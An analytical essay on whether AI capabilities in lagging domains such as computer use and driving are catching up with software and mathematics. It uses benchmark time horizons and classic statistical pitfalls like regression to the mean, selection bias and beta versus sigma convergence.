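By mid-2026, OSWorld-Verified could no longer separate the best systems well. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, scored 83.4%. By then, XLANG Lab and its collaborators had released a much harder benchmark, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the median task in the original OSWorld.

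In one task, the system has to claim expenses for a conference and a talk. It must read the travel policy, match emailed receipts with bank records, find the employee number in an old claim, prepare the attachments and submit a new claim. Other tasks involve editing video or rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. In some tasks, messages arrive while the system is working and change what it has to do.

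Scripts check an average of 27 points per task, and a task counts as complete only if every check passes. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks, the highest share in the paper. Its partial score, which gives credit for each check passed, was 54.8%.

Partial scores can't be compared with scores on the original benchmark, which count completed tasks. In one attempt at the expense claim, the system took almost 500 steps and submitted the form. It earned a partial score of 76%, but the task was incomplete because the claim had errors in the daily allowance and lacked some supporting images. Systems with similar partial scores can also differ in how many tasks they complete. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 completed only 13.0% of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. Epoch AI uses full completion for its main chart of the benchmark.

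Completion fell as tasks got longer, at least for those that take people more than about two hours. These results come from the paper's breakdown by human time, where Opus 4.7 completed slightly fewer tasks than in its best run:

| Time for a skilled person | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% |
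| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

This breakdown lets us estimate the slope instead of assuming it. If we assign each group a typical time (25 minutes for the shortest and 230 for the longest), the curve that best fits GPT-5.5's results has a slope of about 0.6. That matches METR's default, but with only 15 completed tasks, the true slope could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1.

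GPT-5.5's fitted horizon is about eight minutes, close to the 6.6 minutes that the older benchmark gave for GPT-5.4. This agreement is encouraging because the older benchmark's tasks are mostly shorter than the horizon, while the new benchmark's are longer. But eight minutes is well below the typical length of even the shortest group of tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on the slope. A slope of 0.3 would give a horizon of about one minute, and a slope of 1.0 about 17 minutes.

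The time a task takes a person is also an incomplete measure of how difficult it is for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that on tasks that take a person less than half an hour, AI systems averaged partial scores above 70% on only 11% of them and below 30% on 44%. In one booking task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across the page. A person closes it easily, but an AI system clicks where the pop-up was in its last screenshot, and by then it has moved. The paper concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partly to computer use. If a system still can't do some very short tasks, the fitted curve will underestimate its time horizon on routine work and overestimate its chance of success on tasks like the booking one.

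The benchmark also measures more than skill with a mouse and keyboard. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, files or programming interfaces in 71% of its attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the progress in computer use may therefore come from models getting better at software.

Scores on the new benchmark rose sharply within months. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* results page reports that Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks at its highest effort setting, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completed 39.3%. Opus 5 had done no better than Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, so a large improvement had not shown up on the older benchmark.

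Newer systems may have improved further, but the available figures are partial scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a partial score of 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra 72.6% in early September. It lists Opus 5 at 70.6%, but Snorkel AI reports scores for the same model ranging from 64.9% at medium effort to 77.7% at maximum. Differences of a few points between systems may therefore reflect the settings used.

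If we assume a slope of 0.6 and the same mix of task lengths, Opus 4.8's full-completion score gives a horizon of about 15 minutes and Opus 5's gives about an hour. That is a gain of about two doublings, but two systems aren't enough to establish a growth rate. The estimate for Opus 5 is less sensitive to the assumed slope because its score of 44% is near the middle of the benchmark's range. Slopes from 0.3 to 1.0 give horizons between about 50 and 70 minutes.

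Computer use thus reached a one-hour horizon around the end of July 2026, about 17 months after software did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is shorter than METR's two-year lag, but progress on software had also sped up, so the ratio between the two horizons could have stayed the same. If software's horizon kept doubling every three to four months from the 12 hours Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February, it would have been 30 to 45 hours by the end of July, roughly 25 to 40 times as long as Opus 5's on OSWorld 2.0.

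That would be a smaller gap than the 63-fold one in early 2025. It is the best evidence that computer use has begun to catch up, but it is weak. The software horizon is extrapolated beyond what METR's tasks can measure, and the human times on OSWorld 2.0 come from broad ranges given by two annotators per task. A twofold error in either horizon could remove most or all of the apparent narrowing.

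## Do lower-starting domains grow faster, or do noise and selection make it look so?

If lagging domains catch up, domains that started with the shortest time horizons should have doubled them most often. Only five domains have estimates for both starting horizon and growth rate, and some of those estimates are rough.

| Domain | Starting horizon | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 12 seconds, spring 2024 | 2.7 |
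| Software (METR's tasks) | 5 minutes, spring 2024 | 4.1 |
| Mathematics (Mock AIME) | About 5 minutes, around spring 2024 | 4 |
| Driving (Tesla) | About 15 minutes, 2022 | 0.6 |
| Written office work (MIT FutureTech) | About 20 hours, mid-2024 | 4.4 |

The driving figure comes from Kwa's preliminary chart, which put Tesla near software's level of an hour and a half in 2025, after a sixfold gain in three years. The office-work figure is a very rough estimate of where MIT FutureTech's flat success curve crossed 50%.

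In a straight-line fit to the first four domains, each doubling of the starting horizon goes with 0.13 fewer doublings a year, which is the direction the catch-up idea predicts. Without Tesla, the slope is +0.30, so domains with longer starting horizons grew faster. With all five domains, it is +0.10. Adding or leaving out a single domain can therefore reverse the sign of the slope.

Driving fits the catch-up idea best, since it started highest of the first four domains and grew by far the slowest. But its horizon measures how often a car makes mistakes on familiar work, so a 15-minute start in driving isn't comparable to a 15-minute start in software.

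Mathematics grew fast, but the evidence that it started low is weaker than it first appeared. Kwa's preliminary chart implied that the horizon for mathematics had been under two minutes a year earlier, well below software's. The shortest question on the Mock AIME exam counts as a task of about five minutes, so a two-minute horizon is a guess about problems easier than any on the exam. METR left such guesses out of the growth rates in its fuller comparison. At four doublings a year, mathematics would have passed the five-minute mark around spring 2024, when software had about the same horizon.

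Computer use started far below everything else in the table but grew somewhat more slowly than software, so a low start alone was not enough to produce the fastest growth.

Robotics results don't support the catch-up idea either. On RLBench, which tests simulated robot arms, the horizon started low in 2022, at about the length of one of the short tasks, and then grew by only about 1.2 doublings a year.

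Board and card games have a longer history. METR notes that a chess program surpassed the best humans in 1997, but that programs didn't do so in Go until 2016 or in poker until 2017 to 2019. Go caught up with chess, but it took almost 20 years, so we shouldn't assume that lags are short, even between two board games.

In the MIT FutureTech study of office work, Mertens and colleagues found similar gains across 22 job families, which also counts against catch-up. This comparison has to use success rates because longer tasks weren't detectably harder in about half the families, so the time horizon has no clear meaning there.

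In the same study, models improved about as much on long tasks, where they had been weaker, as on short ones, so the gap remained. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length among frontier models from 2023 and 2024, and by 0.28 among those from 2025. This is the best evidence against a general tendency to catch up, though it covers only short written answers over about two years.

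### Regression to the mean, from heights to economies

Even a clear downward slope wouldn't prove that low starters had caught up. Statisticians have known why since the 19th century, when *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, by the English scientist Francis Galton, compared the heights of 930 adult children with their parents' heights. Galton multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, then averaged each couple's heights.

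Galton found that children of unusually tall parents were taller than average, but by less than their parents. If the parents' average height was three inches above the population's, their children were about two inches above it. Short parents likewise had children closer to the average. He thought this happened because children inherit partly from more distant ancestors, whose average height is ordinary.

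Read in the other direction, the same table also shows regression. A man three inches above average had parents who were, on average, only one inch above it. Children can't have pulled their parents towards the average, so this needs a different explanation. Galton noted that there are far more ordinary couples than exceptional ones, so an exceptional man is more likely to be the unusually tall son of ordinary parents. (The two fractions differ partly because an average of two parents varies less than one person's height.)

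Regression to the mean therefore works both forward and backward in time. Measurement error can cause it, but so can real but temporary differences. If AI companies neglect a field for a year and then return to it, its horizon will start low and grow fast, even if fields that start low have no general growth advantage.

Economists later made the same mistake. *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (Friedman, 1992) begins with a 1930s book in which Horace Secrist claimed that businesses were converging in size. Secrist grouped firms by their position in the first year and followed each group's average. The statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out that if Secrist had grouped them by their position in the last year, the averages would have moved apart.

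Almost 60 years later, Friedman found the same mistake in work on 16 industrialised countries. A chart showed that countries with lower productivity in 1950 had grown faster up to 1979, and a reviewer took this to confirm that countries were converging. Friedman redrew the chart with productivity in 1979 on the horizontal axis. Japan and the United States still fitted the pattern of convergence, but the other 14 countries showed no significant relationship between productivity and growth.

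Friedman considered another chart in the same work proper evidence of convergence, because it showed that the spread of productivity between the countries had narrowed. He objected to the comparison of growth with starting levels because it would have looked much the same without any convergence.

A similar mistake affected medical trials. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials in which blood pressure drugs seemed most effective in the patients with the highest initial readings. The pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis. A very high first reading is partly a temporary rise, so the next one would probably have been lower even without the drug.

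### How much false catch-up noise can create

The size of the effect can be calculated. We measure horizons in doublings, so a domain at 4 minutes is two doublings above one at 1 minute. Let x be a domain's true starting horizon and b the true effect of the start on growth. If b is −0.2, a domain that starts one doubling lower gains 0.2 doublings more over the period. If b is zero, there is no catch-up. The measured values are:

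measured start = x + e₁

measured growth = a + bx + u + e₂ − e₁

Here, a is the growth common to all domains, u is the random variation in true growth, and e₁ and e₂ are the measurement errors at the start and end. The starting error e₁ appears in both lines with opposite signs, so measuring a domain's start one doubling too low raises its measured growth by one doubling.

The slope of measured growth against measured start is their covariance divided by the variance of the measured start. If the errors and u are random and unrelated to x or to one another, this gives:

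slope = (b × var(x) − var(e₁)) / (var(x) + var(e₁))

slope = λb − (1 − λ)

λ is the share of the variance in measured starts that is real. With perfect measurement, λ is 1 and the slope equals b. If λ is below 1, the measured slope will be negative even when b is zero. The formula is a rearrangement of a correction that Chiolero and colleagues attribute to the statistician Blomqvist.

Suppose the true starts have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, and so do the errors. This is a reasonable guess for the bunched domains on Kwa's chart. Five domains within a factor of three of one another would have a spread of about 0.7, and errors of that size would put about two-thirds of the measurements within a factor of 1.6 of the truth. Then:

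var(x) = var(e₁) = 0.7² = 0.49

λ = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.49) = 0.5

slope with no catch-up (b = 0) = −0.5

A domain whose starting level measures two doublings below the average would seem to gain one doubling more than the others, even if all of them had grown equally. This false gain is spread over the whole period, so over three years it would be about 0.17 doublings a year for each doubling below the average. A longer record makes the yearly effect smaller.

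If a sixth domain's true start were 5.6 doublings, or about 50-fold, below the others' average, much as computer use was, the variance of the true starts would rise about tenfold, to 4.85. With the errors unchanged, λ would rise to 0.91 and the false slope would shrink to −0.09. With nine domains, one of them equally far behind, the false slope would be −0.12.

Noise of this size therefore can't create much false catch-up in a comparison that includes computer use, but the slope in that comparison depends almost entirely on computer use. With six domains and errors of 0.7 doublings, the margin of error on the slope is about ±0.5 even if true growth is the same in every domain, so the test couldn't distinguish strong catch-up from none.

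Only errors that affect the start and end differently cause this problem. Overestimating all the human times by the same factor doesn't cause it, but errors in only the earliest results do. METR describes a likely example. Its earliest result for LiveCodeBench, the competitive programming benchmark, was for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better. Leaving out the best early model makes a field's starting point look too low and its growth look too fast.

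The comparison of job families is also noisy. Farming, fishing and forestry has only 175 ratings in the study by Mertens and colleagues. If half were for older models and half for newer ones, each half's success rate would have a standard error of about five percentage points. The spread between job families is about six points. Noise that large should make weak families appear to catch up, but the study found broadly similar gains across families, which strengthens its evidence against catch-up.

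### Ways around the trap

In 1962, the statistician Oldham suggested comparing growth with the average of the starting and ending scores instead of with the starting score. An upward error in the starting score lowers measured growth, and one in the ending score raises it, but both raise the average. If the errors in the two scores are equally large, their effects on the correlation between growth and the average cancel out.

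In the example with no catch-up and λ of 0.5, the slope is −0.5 if we compare growth with the measured start, as Secrist did, and +0.5 if we compare it with the measured end. Oldham's version compares growth with the average of the two and gives the correct slope of zero.

Oldham's method fails, however, when domains really grow at different rates. Fast growers end higher, which raises their average and makes leaders appear to pull away. If true growth in the example varied at random with a standard deviation of one doubling, Oldham's slope would be about +0.5, even though the starting level still had no effect. Growth in AI domains varies by more than that in a single year, from 0.6 doublings for Tesla to over four for software.

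Chiolero and colleagues found this weakness in simulations. They simulated yearly body mass index measurements for 500 children from age 5 to 10, and made the heavier children gain faster. The ordinary correlation between growth and starting value was always too low. Oldham's method also missed the true value in most scenarios, because it correlates growth with the level halfway through the period. Blomqvist's correction was accurate on average, but only when the researchers knew how large the measurement errors were.

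Nobody knows how much of the variance in AI domains' measured starting horizons comes from error, and the estimate of catch-up depends heavily on that share. Suppose a chart of many domains showed a slope of −0.3 between starting horizon and growth. If error made up 10% of the variance in starting horizons, Blomqvist's correction would give a true slope of −0.22, so lagging domains would really be catching up. At 30%, the true slope would be zero, and at 50% it would be +0.4, so leaders would be pulling away.

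A safer option is to estimate a domain's starting level and its growth from separate data. For example, WebArena could be used to estimate where computer use began, and OSWorld to estimate how fast it improved. If the errors on the two benchmarks are unrelated, the expected slope is λb, which underestimates any real catch-up but doesn't create false catch-up. The method fails if both benchmarks have the same fault, such as leaving out the same early model. It also needs at least two good benchmarks in every domain, and few domains besides software, mathematics and computer use have them.

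When subjects are measured on more than two dates, Chiolero and colleagues recommend a model that estimates every subject's starting level and growth rate together. AI benchmarks usually have results for many systems, so this approach is possible within each domain. The model would reduce the noise in each domain's estimated starting level, but five domains would still be too few to reveal a general pattern.

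### Why low starters with slow growth are missing

The choice of benchmarks can create false catch-up even when every measurement is perfect. For example, the economist William Baumol found that the productivity of 16 rich nations had converged since 1870. *Have Productivity Levels Converged?* argued that his data covered only countries that had since become rich. A country that was poor in 1870 could be in the sample only if it had grown fast, so convergence was "guaranteed by construction".

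AI benchmarks may go through a similar filter. Designers want tasks that current systems fail but that will soon show differences between systems, since a benchmark on which every system scores zero for years attracts few results. METR considers it plausible that benchmarks favour fields likely to progress in the months after publication. This would make AI progress look faster overall, and if the filter is stricter for domains that start low, it would also make them falsely appear to catch up.

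Suppose AI performance starts low in 20 fields and high in another 20, and half of each group grows fast, so the starting level has no effect on growth. Researchers build benchmarks for eight of the ten fields that start low and grow fast, but for only two of the ten that start low and grow slowly. Among the high starters, they cover five fast fields and five slow ones. In the published results, 80% of low starters grow fast, compared with 50% of high starters. The choice of which fields to benchmark would create this gap even if every benchmark were accurate.

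Nobody has a list of the benchmarks that researchers considered but didn't build, so the size of this effect is unknown. But the domains that seem to be catching up least are also unusual choices for a benchmark. OSWorld, which tests mouse and keyboard use, was the only benchmark on Kwa's chart besides driving that tested anything like physical control. It started far lower than the rest and didn't grow faster. Household chores are even harder to test and have no measured growth rate yet. A fuller sample would probably include more fields like these.

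Benchmarks also drop out of the comparison when systems score near the maximum. METR, for example, reasonably dropped its saturated results on the science benchmark GPQA, but this ended the record of a leading field just as systems became strong in it. Further progress can then be measured only on a harder benchmark, where scores start low again. Someone who treats the new benchmark as a new domain will count the same leading field again, this time as a low starter that grew fast.

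The designers' choice of task length can affect the starting horizon too. Suppose two teams test the same field, one with two-minute tasks and the other with two-hour tasks, and both pick tasks hard enough that the best current system completes only 10% of them. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, a 10% score means the horizon is 3.7 doublings below the task length. The system's horizon is then about nine seconds on the first benchmark and about nine minutes on the second, a 60-fold difference that comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

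This could help explain why so many fields were bunched together in mid-2025. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.6 and tasks of similar length, every score between 10% and 90% gives a horizon within a factor of 13 of that length. LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME mostly had tasks that took several minutes to an hour or two, so systems with middling scores were bound to get horizons near that range.

Comparing the two versions of OSWorld partly tests whether horizons in computer use simply follow the length of a benchmark's tasks. Typical tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take people about 48 times as long as those in the original, yet Claude Opus 4.8's estimated horizon is about 12 minutes based on its OSWorld-Verified score and about 15 minutes based on OSWorld 2.0. For its successor, Claude Opus 5, the estimates are about 12 minutes and an hour, probably because the older test was nearly saturated. Task length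 therefore doesn't determine the horizon, though it can still distort it several-fold.

### Faster growth doesn't guarantee a smaller spread

Suppose better data did show that low starters grow faster. The domains still might not become more alike. Economists call faster growth by low starters beta convergence (which has nothing to do with METR's slope β) and a shrinking spread sigma convergence. Four imaginary domains show how the first can happen without the second:

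| Domain | Start | Doublings | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minute | 1 | 2 minutes |
| B | 1 minute | 5 | 32 minutes |
| C | 16 minutes | 0 | 16 minutes |
| D | 16 minutes | 4 | 256 minutes |

The two low starters grew faster on average, gaining three doublings compared with two for the two high starters. But the ratio of the longest horizon to the shortest widened from 16 to 128. Domain B overtook domain C, while domain A fell far behind.

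The general rule, leaving out measurement error, is:

variance at the end = (1 + b)² × variance at the start + variance of random growth

In the table, b is −0.25, because domains that start four doublings lower grow by one more doubling on average. The starting variance is 4. Within each pair, growth is two doublings above or below the pair's average, which also gives a variance of 4. Catch-up cuts the starting variance by almost half, to 0.75² × 4 = 2.25, but uneven growth adds 4, so the final variance is 6.25.

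By the same rule, if random growth is unrelated to the starting level, the spread can shrink only if b is negative. A real narrowing of the spread is therefore evidence that low starters grew faster, but their faster growth doesn't show that the spread narrowed.

This has happened in real economies. Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, discuss evidence that poorer parts of the United States have tended to grow faster. But they found no narrowing of the spread in incomes across more than 3,000 US counties or within the large majority of states. In many cases the spread had widened significantly.

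Quah (1993), in *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis*, showed that when growth is plotted against starting income, the slope can be positive or negative even if the overall distribution of incomes stays the same. Height in families, which Galton studied, is an example. Very tall parents tend to have somewhat shorter children, but other very tall people are born to ordinary parents, so heights can vary as much in the next generation as in the last. When Quah looked directly at the distribution of national incomes, he found that they tended to move apart.

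Friedman, following Hotelling, recommended testing for a shrinking spread by measuring the spread itself over time. Comparing growth with the final level can also help, because if domains that end higher grew more slowly, the spread must have narrowed. Cannon and Duck (2000), in *Galton's Fallacy and Economic Convergence*, defended this use of final levels against a later critic.

AI domains don't pass this test. In early 2025, computer use had a horizon of about a minute, software an hour, driving about an hour and a half, and mathematics very roughly 100 minutes. A line through their growth rates, plotted against those horizons, is almost flat. The gaps between domains could still be narrowing, but only a clear downward slope would show that, and four domains are too few to establish one.

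Oldham's comparison also tests the spread, because its slope is negative exactly when the final values vary less than the starting ones. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) therefore compare the two variances directly to study whether stroke patients with the worst movement problems recover the most, using a test scored out of 66. They caution that the spread can also shrink because many patients reach the top of the scale. Benchmarks close to saturation have the same problem.

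Better measurement can also shrink the measured spread. The economist Moses Abramovitz pointed out to Friedman that Hotelling's test assumes equally large errors in the years compared, and Friedman accepted that improving data might explain a significant part of the apparent convergence between countries before 1940. Early AI results are also often the least reliable. If the true spread between domains stayed at 0.7 doublings while the errors fell from 0.7 to 0.35, the measured spread would shrink from about 1.0 to 0.8.

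Even a real narrowing may be temporary. Suppose software and driving both have horizons of 100 minutes, as they roughly did in mid-2025, and that software doubles three times a year while driving doubles 0.6 times:

| | One year before | At the crossing | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12.5 minutes | 100 minutes | 800 minutes |
| Driving | 66 minutes | 100 minutes | 152 minutes |
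| Gap | 5.3-fold | None | 5.3-fold |

Neither domain changes its rate of growth. But a comparison over the first year would show the lower starter catching up, while one beginning a few months after the crossing would show that same domain, now in the lead, pulling away. Chiolero and colleagues describe a similar dependence on timing. Epidemiologists call it the horse-racing effect, because the horses in front partway through a race tend to be the faster ones.

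## What would make lagging domains speed up, or leading ones slow down?

Growth rates from five domains can't show whether lagging domains tend to catch up. Another approach is to look at what causes growth, because some causes would narrow the gap between software and a field like computer use, while others would widen it.

### Shared ability

If a single ability governs how well AI models do at everything, better models should be better in every field. Benchmark results partly fit this. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

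Principal component analysis summarizes many such correlations in one figure, the largest share of the variation between models that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores can capture. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied it to 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (each one model at one effort setting) from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The best weighted sum, called the first component, captured 79.4% of the variation. In random data of the same size, it would rarely capture more than 15%.

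*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar figure, 75%, for 10 benchmarks and 156 models, but it used scores from the same leaderboard. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures only about half of the variation. Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include tests of computer use, video and games. Epoch also estimated missing scores from those of similar models.

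Epoch also found a second, weaker component, of borderline statistical significance. Models score high on it if they are unusually good for their general level at computer use and other multi-step tasks, but unusually bad at video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was among the bottom five. Scores on computer use and advanced mathematics can therefore vary partly independently.

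High correlations between benchmark scores don't prove that a shared ability exists. Suppose a company improves its models' coding and medical knowledge every year through two unrelated training programmes. Every new model would beat every old one on both kinds of test, so the scores would correlate almost perfectly. Epoch calls this the "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" world in which one ability drives everything, and says benchmark scores look roughly the same in both.

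Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. In an analysis that split the benchmarks' shared variation among three factors, this lowered the share of the first, general factor from 74.5% to 59.6%. Most of the general factor seems to remain among models of the same age, but the margin of error on the drop runs from −5 to 33 points. A company with a larger budget could still lead in every field by training for each one separately.

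A strong shared ability would make fields speed up and slow down together, but it wouldn't make lagging fields catch up, because fields can still grow at different rates. Suppose each unit of general ability adds three doublings to the horizon for software and one to the horizon for office work. The two horizons would be perfectly correlated, but the gap between them would widen by two doublings with each unit. The evidence also covers only tests that the same language models can take. Cars and robots often run on separate systems, which a better language model might not improve.

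The general factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked four older benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer suggests that these models, which work through a problem at length before answering, pulled ahead on problems that need a long search, while other models did relatively better on broad recall.

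That would suggest specialisation, which could widen gaps between fields, but the last period has only four models. With so few, the first component must capture at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Some of the benchmarks were probably also close to saturation by then, which leaves few real differences to correlate.

### Training where a program can check the answer

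Companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This requires an easy way to tell success from failure. Software can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, or test a piece of code, without a human judge. If companies make most of their gains on tasks like these, mathematics and software should improve faster than fields in which people have to judge the result.

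The most direct evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which looked for a change of pace on four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from individual questions on several benchmarks;
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which means constant progress. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and for the rest. A third allowed one change of slope if the data supported it. The other five could bend upwards. They ranged from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, with quadratic, power-law and exponential curves in between.

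A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest results, measured how well the curve predicted later ones, then added one more result to the fit and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. Its broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, which included using only record-setting models or only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

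Progress accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

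The three measures that accelerated aren't independent, because the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks as Epoch's mathematics index. The time horizon may also overstate the acceleration, because reasoning models appeared while frontier models were crossing the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks.

Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to all domains. All three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these fields, and a program can easily check the answers. Epoch also can't isolate the cause, because companies began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

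WeirdML complicates the explanation, because a program can score its tasks too. Epoch suggests the unusual format matters. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. If so, a checkable answer isn't enough, and gains also depend on whether companies have trained on similar tasks. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change of pace.

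Companies probably train on tasks similar to METR's. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of METR's original tasks between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI has openly targeted these skills in its Codex models. The essay doesn't claim that companies are trying to improve their position on METR's chart, since they have other reasons to want these skills. But it argues that the trend is unlikely to apply to work that companies care about less.

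METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to score are easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It doesn't know whether AI performance on real work lags by a constant factor or falls further behind every year.

Some fields outside the lead also have verifiable tasks. Scripts score OSWorld's desktop tasks, and companies can run many virtual computers at once, so computer use is well suited to this kind of training even though its scores started low. Targeted training could speed up computer use while work that people have to judge falls behind. The office-work results don't settle whether this is happening, because people judged the answers in both the MIT FutureTech study, where scores rose slowly, and GDPval, where they rose much faster.

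### Obstacles that developers can remove

A field may lag because of one defect, such as inaccurate clicking in computer use, and improve quickly once developers fix it. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts at OSWorld tasks and found misplaced mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents, based on GPT-4V, often wrote a correct and detailed plan but clicked in the wrong place. Some kept missing until they ran out of steps. Others opened an unrelated program by accident and couldn't get back.

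An attempt that failed after a misplaced click may have failed anyway. If misplaced clicks had caused all of these failures, perfect clicking would have raised GPT-4V's score from 5% to at least 76%. Xie and colleagues partly tested this by giving models a text list of the items on the screen and their positions, along with the screenshot. GPT-4V's score rose from about 5% to 12% and GPT-4o's from about 5% to 11%, while two Gemini models did slightly worse than with the screenshot alone.

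With METR's usual slope of 0.6, a rise from 5% to 12% is about one and a half doublings of the time horizon, while computer use trailed the leading fields by five to seven doublings in 2025. The list may understate the value of accurate clicking, because models still had to find the right item on it. Even so, clicking was probably one of several obstacles, and most attempts that involved a misplaced click would have failed anyway.

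Inaccurate clicking still limited agents in mid-2025. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) found that agents' success rose roughly in proportion to how accurately they located items on the screen, and that adding a specialised model to locate those items raised success sharply.

By 2026, other errors were more common on OSWorld than misplaced clicks. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) classified the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. An AI model assigned the labels, and one failure could have several. Misplaced clicks appeared in 27.5% of failures, and mistakes in planning or in understanding the task appeared in 82.6%. In 67.1%, the agent overlooked an operation that wasn't visible on the screen, such as a command inside a menu.

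The fall from over 75% to 27.5% is an imperfect measure of progress, because Choi and colleagues counted a misplaced click only when the agent had chosen the right target. In the same study, misplaced clicks were still involved in 70% of failures on WebForge, a benchmark of web pages with many small targets. On mobile tasks, *NaturalGAIA* (2025) found that errors in carrying out actions were the most common failure, even for advanced models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

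Better instructions don't seem to remove the remaining obstacles. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step guidance on 176 desktop tasks. Its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task, though it finished about a fifth faster. Misplaced clicks are now less prominent on OSWorld and no other single fix is in view, so continued gradual improvement on ordinary desktop tasks seems more likely than another jump.

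### Effort moving to weak areas

Companies could also deliberately help lagging fields catch up. Once their models score near the maximum in mathematics, more training there produces little visible gain, so companies might shift their effort to fields where the models are weak. Lagging fields would then improve faster and leading ones more slowly. There is little direct evidence for this, because companies don't publish how they divide training effort between fields.

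Some indirect evidence is consistent with the idea that targeted training speeds up lagging domains. Epoch says that developers are investing heavily in specialised data, including reinforcement-learning environments for particular industries. OpenAI's GPT-5 was weak, relative to its general level, on the group of tasks that includes the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, but seven months later GPT-5.4 passed the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified. However, higher image resolution may account for part of that gain, and OpenAI's models improved at many other things over the same period.

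Saturation can also keep attention on the same field when researchers respond with harder tests. As models mastered the easier mathematics tests, researchers built harder ones, so Epoch's mathematics index combines contest problems with the much harder FrontierMath. The OSWorld team likewise followed its benchmark with OSWorld 2.0. A company that concentrates on the newest benchmarks may therefore keep working in fields where its models already lead.

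A field can also lag because a company chooses to avoid it, which may be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six of METR's two- to four-hour tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of them were cybersecurity contests and suggests that Anthropic may have been wary of training a potentially dangerous skill. If so, Anthropic could have reduced the lag by choosing to train that skill.

The cost of redirecting effort depends on how much training in one field helps in others. In Epoch's contingent world, companies have to pay for each improvement on each benchmark. They could keep improving their models in many fields at once only while growth and investment gave them enough data and computing power. If money became scarce, they would have to choose between fields, and the most profitable might not be the ones furthest behind.

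### Physical limits

A company can run thousands of coding attempts at once, and a failed attempt uses little more than computing time. A self-driving car has to be driven on real roads, where it can't be allowed to learn by crashing. Useful failures also become harder to collect as the car improves. Version 14 of Tesla's FSD averages 1,950 miles between critical disengagements, so collecting 100 of them takes 195,000 miles of driving. Electrek estimates that unsupervised driving would need an average of 10,000 miles, and collecting 100 critical disengagements would then take a million miles.

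These limits probably slow progress in driving, but they are unlikely to explain the whole lag. The 1.5 million vehicles in Tesla's free trial of version 14.2 could cover a million miles by driving less than a mile each. FSD also improved much faster with version 14 than in earlier years, even though the physical limits were the same.

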